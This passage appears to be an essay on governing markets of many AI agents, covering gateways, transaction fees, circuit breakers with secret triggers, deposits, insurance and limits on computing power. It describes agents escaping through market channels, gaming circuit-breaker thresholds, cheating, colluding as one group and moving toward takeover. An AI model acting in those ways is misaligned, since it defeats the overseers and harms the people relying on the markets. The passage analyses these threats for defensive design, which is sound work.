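If markets were separated, an agent that runs code could not directly call one that reads private data. It would have to go through a monitored gateway. The operating-system kernel seL4 isolates the parts of a single computer in a similar way, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* reports that systems built on it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. Isolating a whole market is harder, because a market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so is also a way for agents to get out. People could approve important actions, but they would soon fall behind. If 10,000 agents each made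 one request an hour and each request took a minute to review, about 167 people would have to be working at all times.

A fee too small to notice on one transaction becomes expensive for an agent that makes a million. Tomašev and colleagues would also charge agents for filling a shared database with repetitive material, which makes everything else harder to find. Such fees tend to drive activity elsewhere. Sweden taxed share trading between 1984 and 1991, and much of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London. The fees would work better if all the large markets charged them.

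*Circuit breakers* would act in stages, first raising fees or slowing down particular agents, then pausing nearly the whole market in an emergency. American stock exchanges adopted breakers after the crash of 1987. They halted trading four times in March 2020, and each time it resumed without the market collapsing. China's exchanges had a worse experience with a rule, introduced in January 2016, that closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days. Many investors apparently rushed to sell before it could lock them in, and the regulator abandoned it within the week.

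AI agents could learn where the limit is and either rush to act before it is reached or stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some of the triggers secret and change them. This makes the breaker harder to evade, but also harder for an honest operator to avoid setting off.

*Deposits.* An agent would have to deposit money before taking on a risky task, and would lose it for malicious or negligent conduct. If cheating brings in 10 units and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit has to exceed 50 for cheating to lose money on average. Ethereum, a blockchain network, already takes part of the deposit from participants who sign contradictory records. A simple program can recognise such a contradiction, but recognising negligence takes judgement. Tomašev and colleagues would leave that judgement to an independent AI overseer, which could have the same blind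 spots as the agents it judges. The deposit also has to be traceable to an owner, so the scheme has all the difficulties of giving AIs lasting identities.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of an agent. If the losses are independent, they add up to around $10 million a year, and a $50 million insurance fund would be ample. If the companies all use the same model and it fails for everyone once in a century, the average annual loss is the same, but the whole $1 billion is lost in a single year. An insurer who understood this would charge less to companies that used a different model from the rest, giving them a financial reason to add variety.

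Limits on computing power come closest to preventing a takeover, because they apply before a group of agents has become too strong to resist. They limit a group's share of total computing power, whereas population pacing limits how many agents a developer runs. Regulators would have to recognise early that a thousand agents with different owners were acting as one group. They would also have to hold back a group that had grown simply because it did good work.

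Safety measures can also put the agents that adopt them at a disadvantage. If careful checking makes an agent 20 per cent slower, customers may choose one that skips it. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but customers will pay extra only if they bear some of the risk or the law requires it. Making customers legally liable for damage their agents do would give them a reason to pay more for careful ones.

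Someone has to run the registers, trigger the circuit breakers and take the deposits. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people or AIs who captured these central systems could disable them or turn them against others. Bostrom similarly concedes that global governance could fail everywhere at once if a harmful ideology took it over. A system of buffers and checks for many AIs can therefore bring back some of the concentrated power its supporters wanted to avoid.

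Dividing the enforcer's powers would reduce this danger. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies that can investigate and intervene. For example, any one of five bodies could pause a market for a day, but a longer pause or the seizure of a deposit would need the agreement of three. An attacker who captured one body could then cause delays but could not take control. However, the market would be interrupted more often. If each body wrongly paused it once every two years, the agents would stop two or three times a year, and hospitals and power companies that relied on them would need another way to keep working until they restarted.
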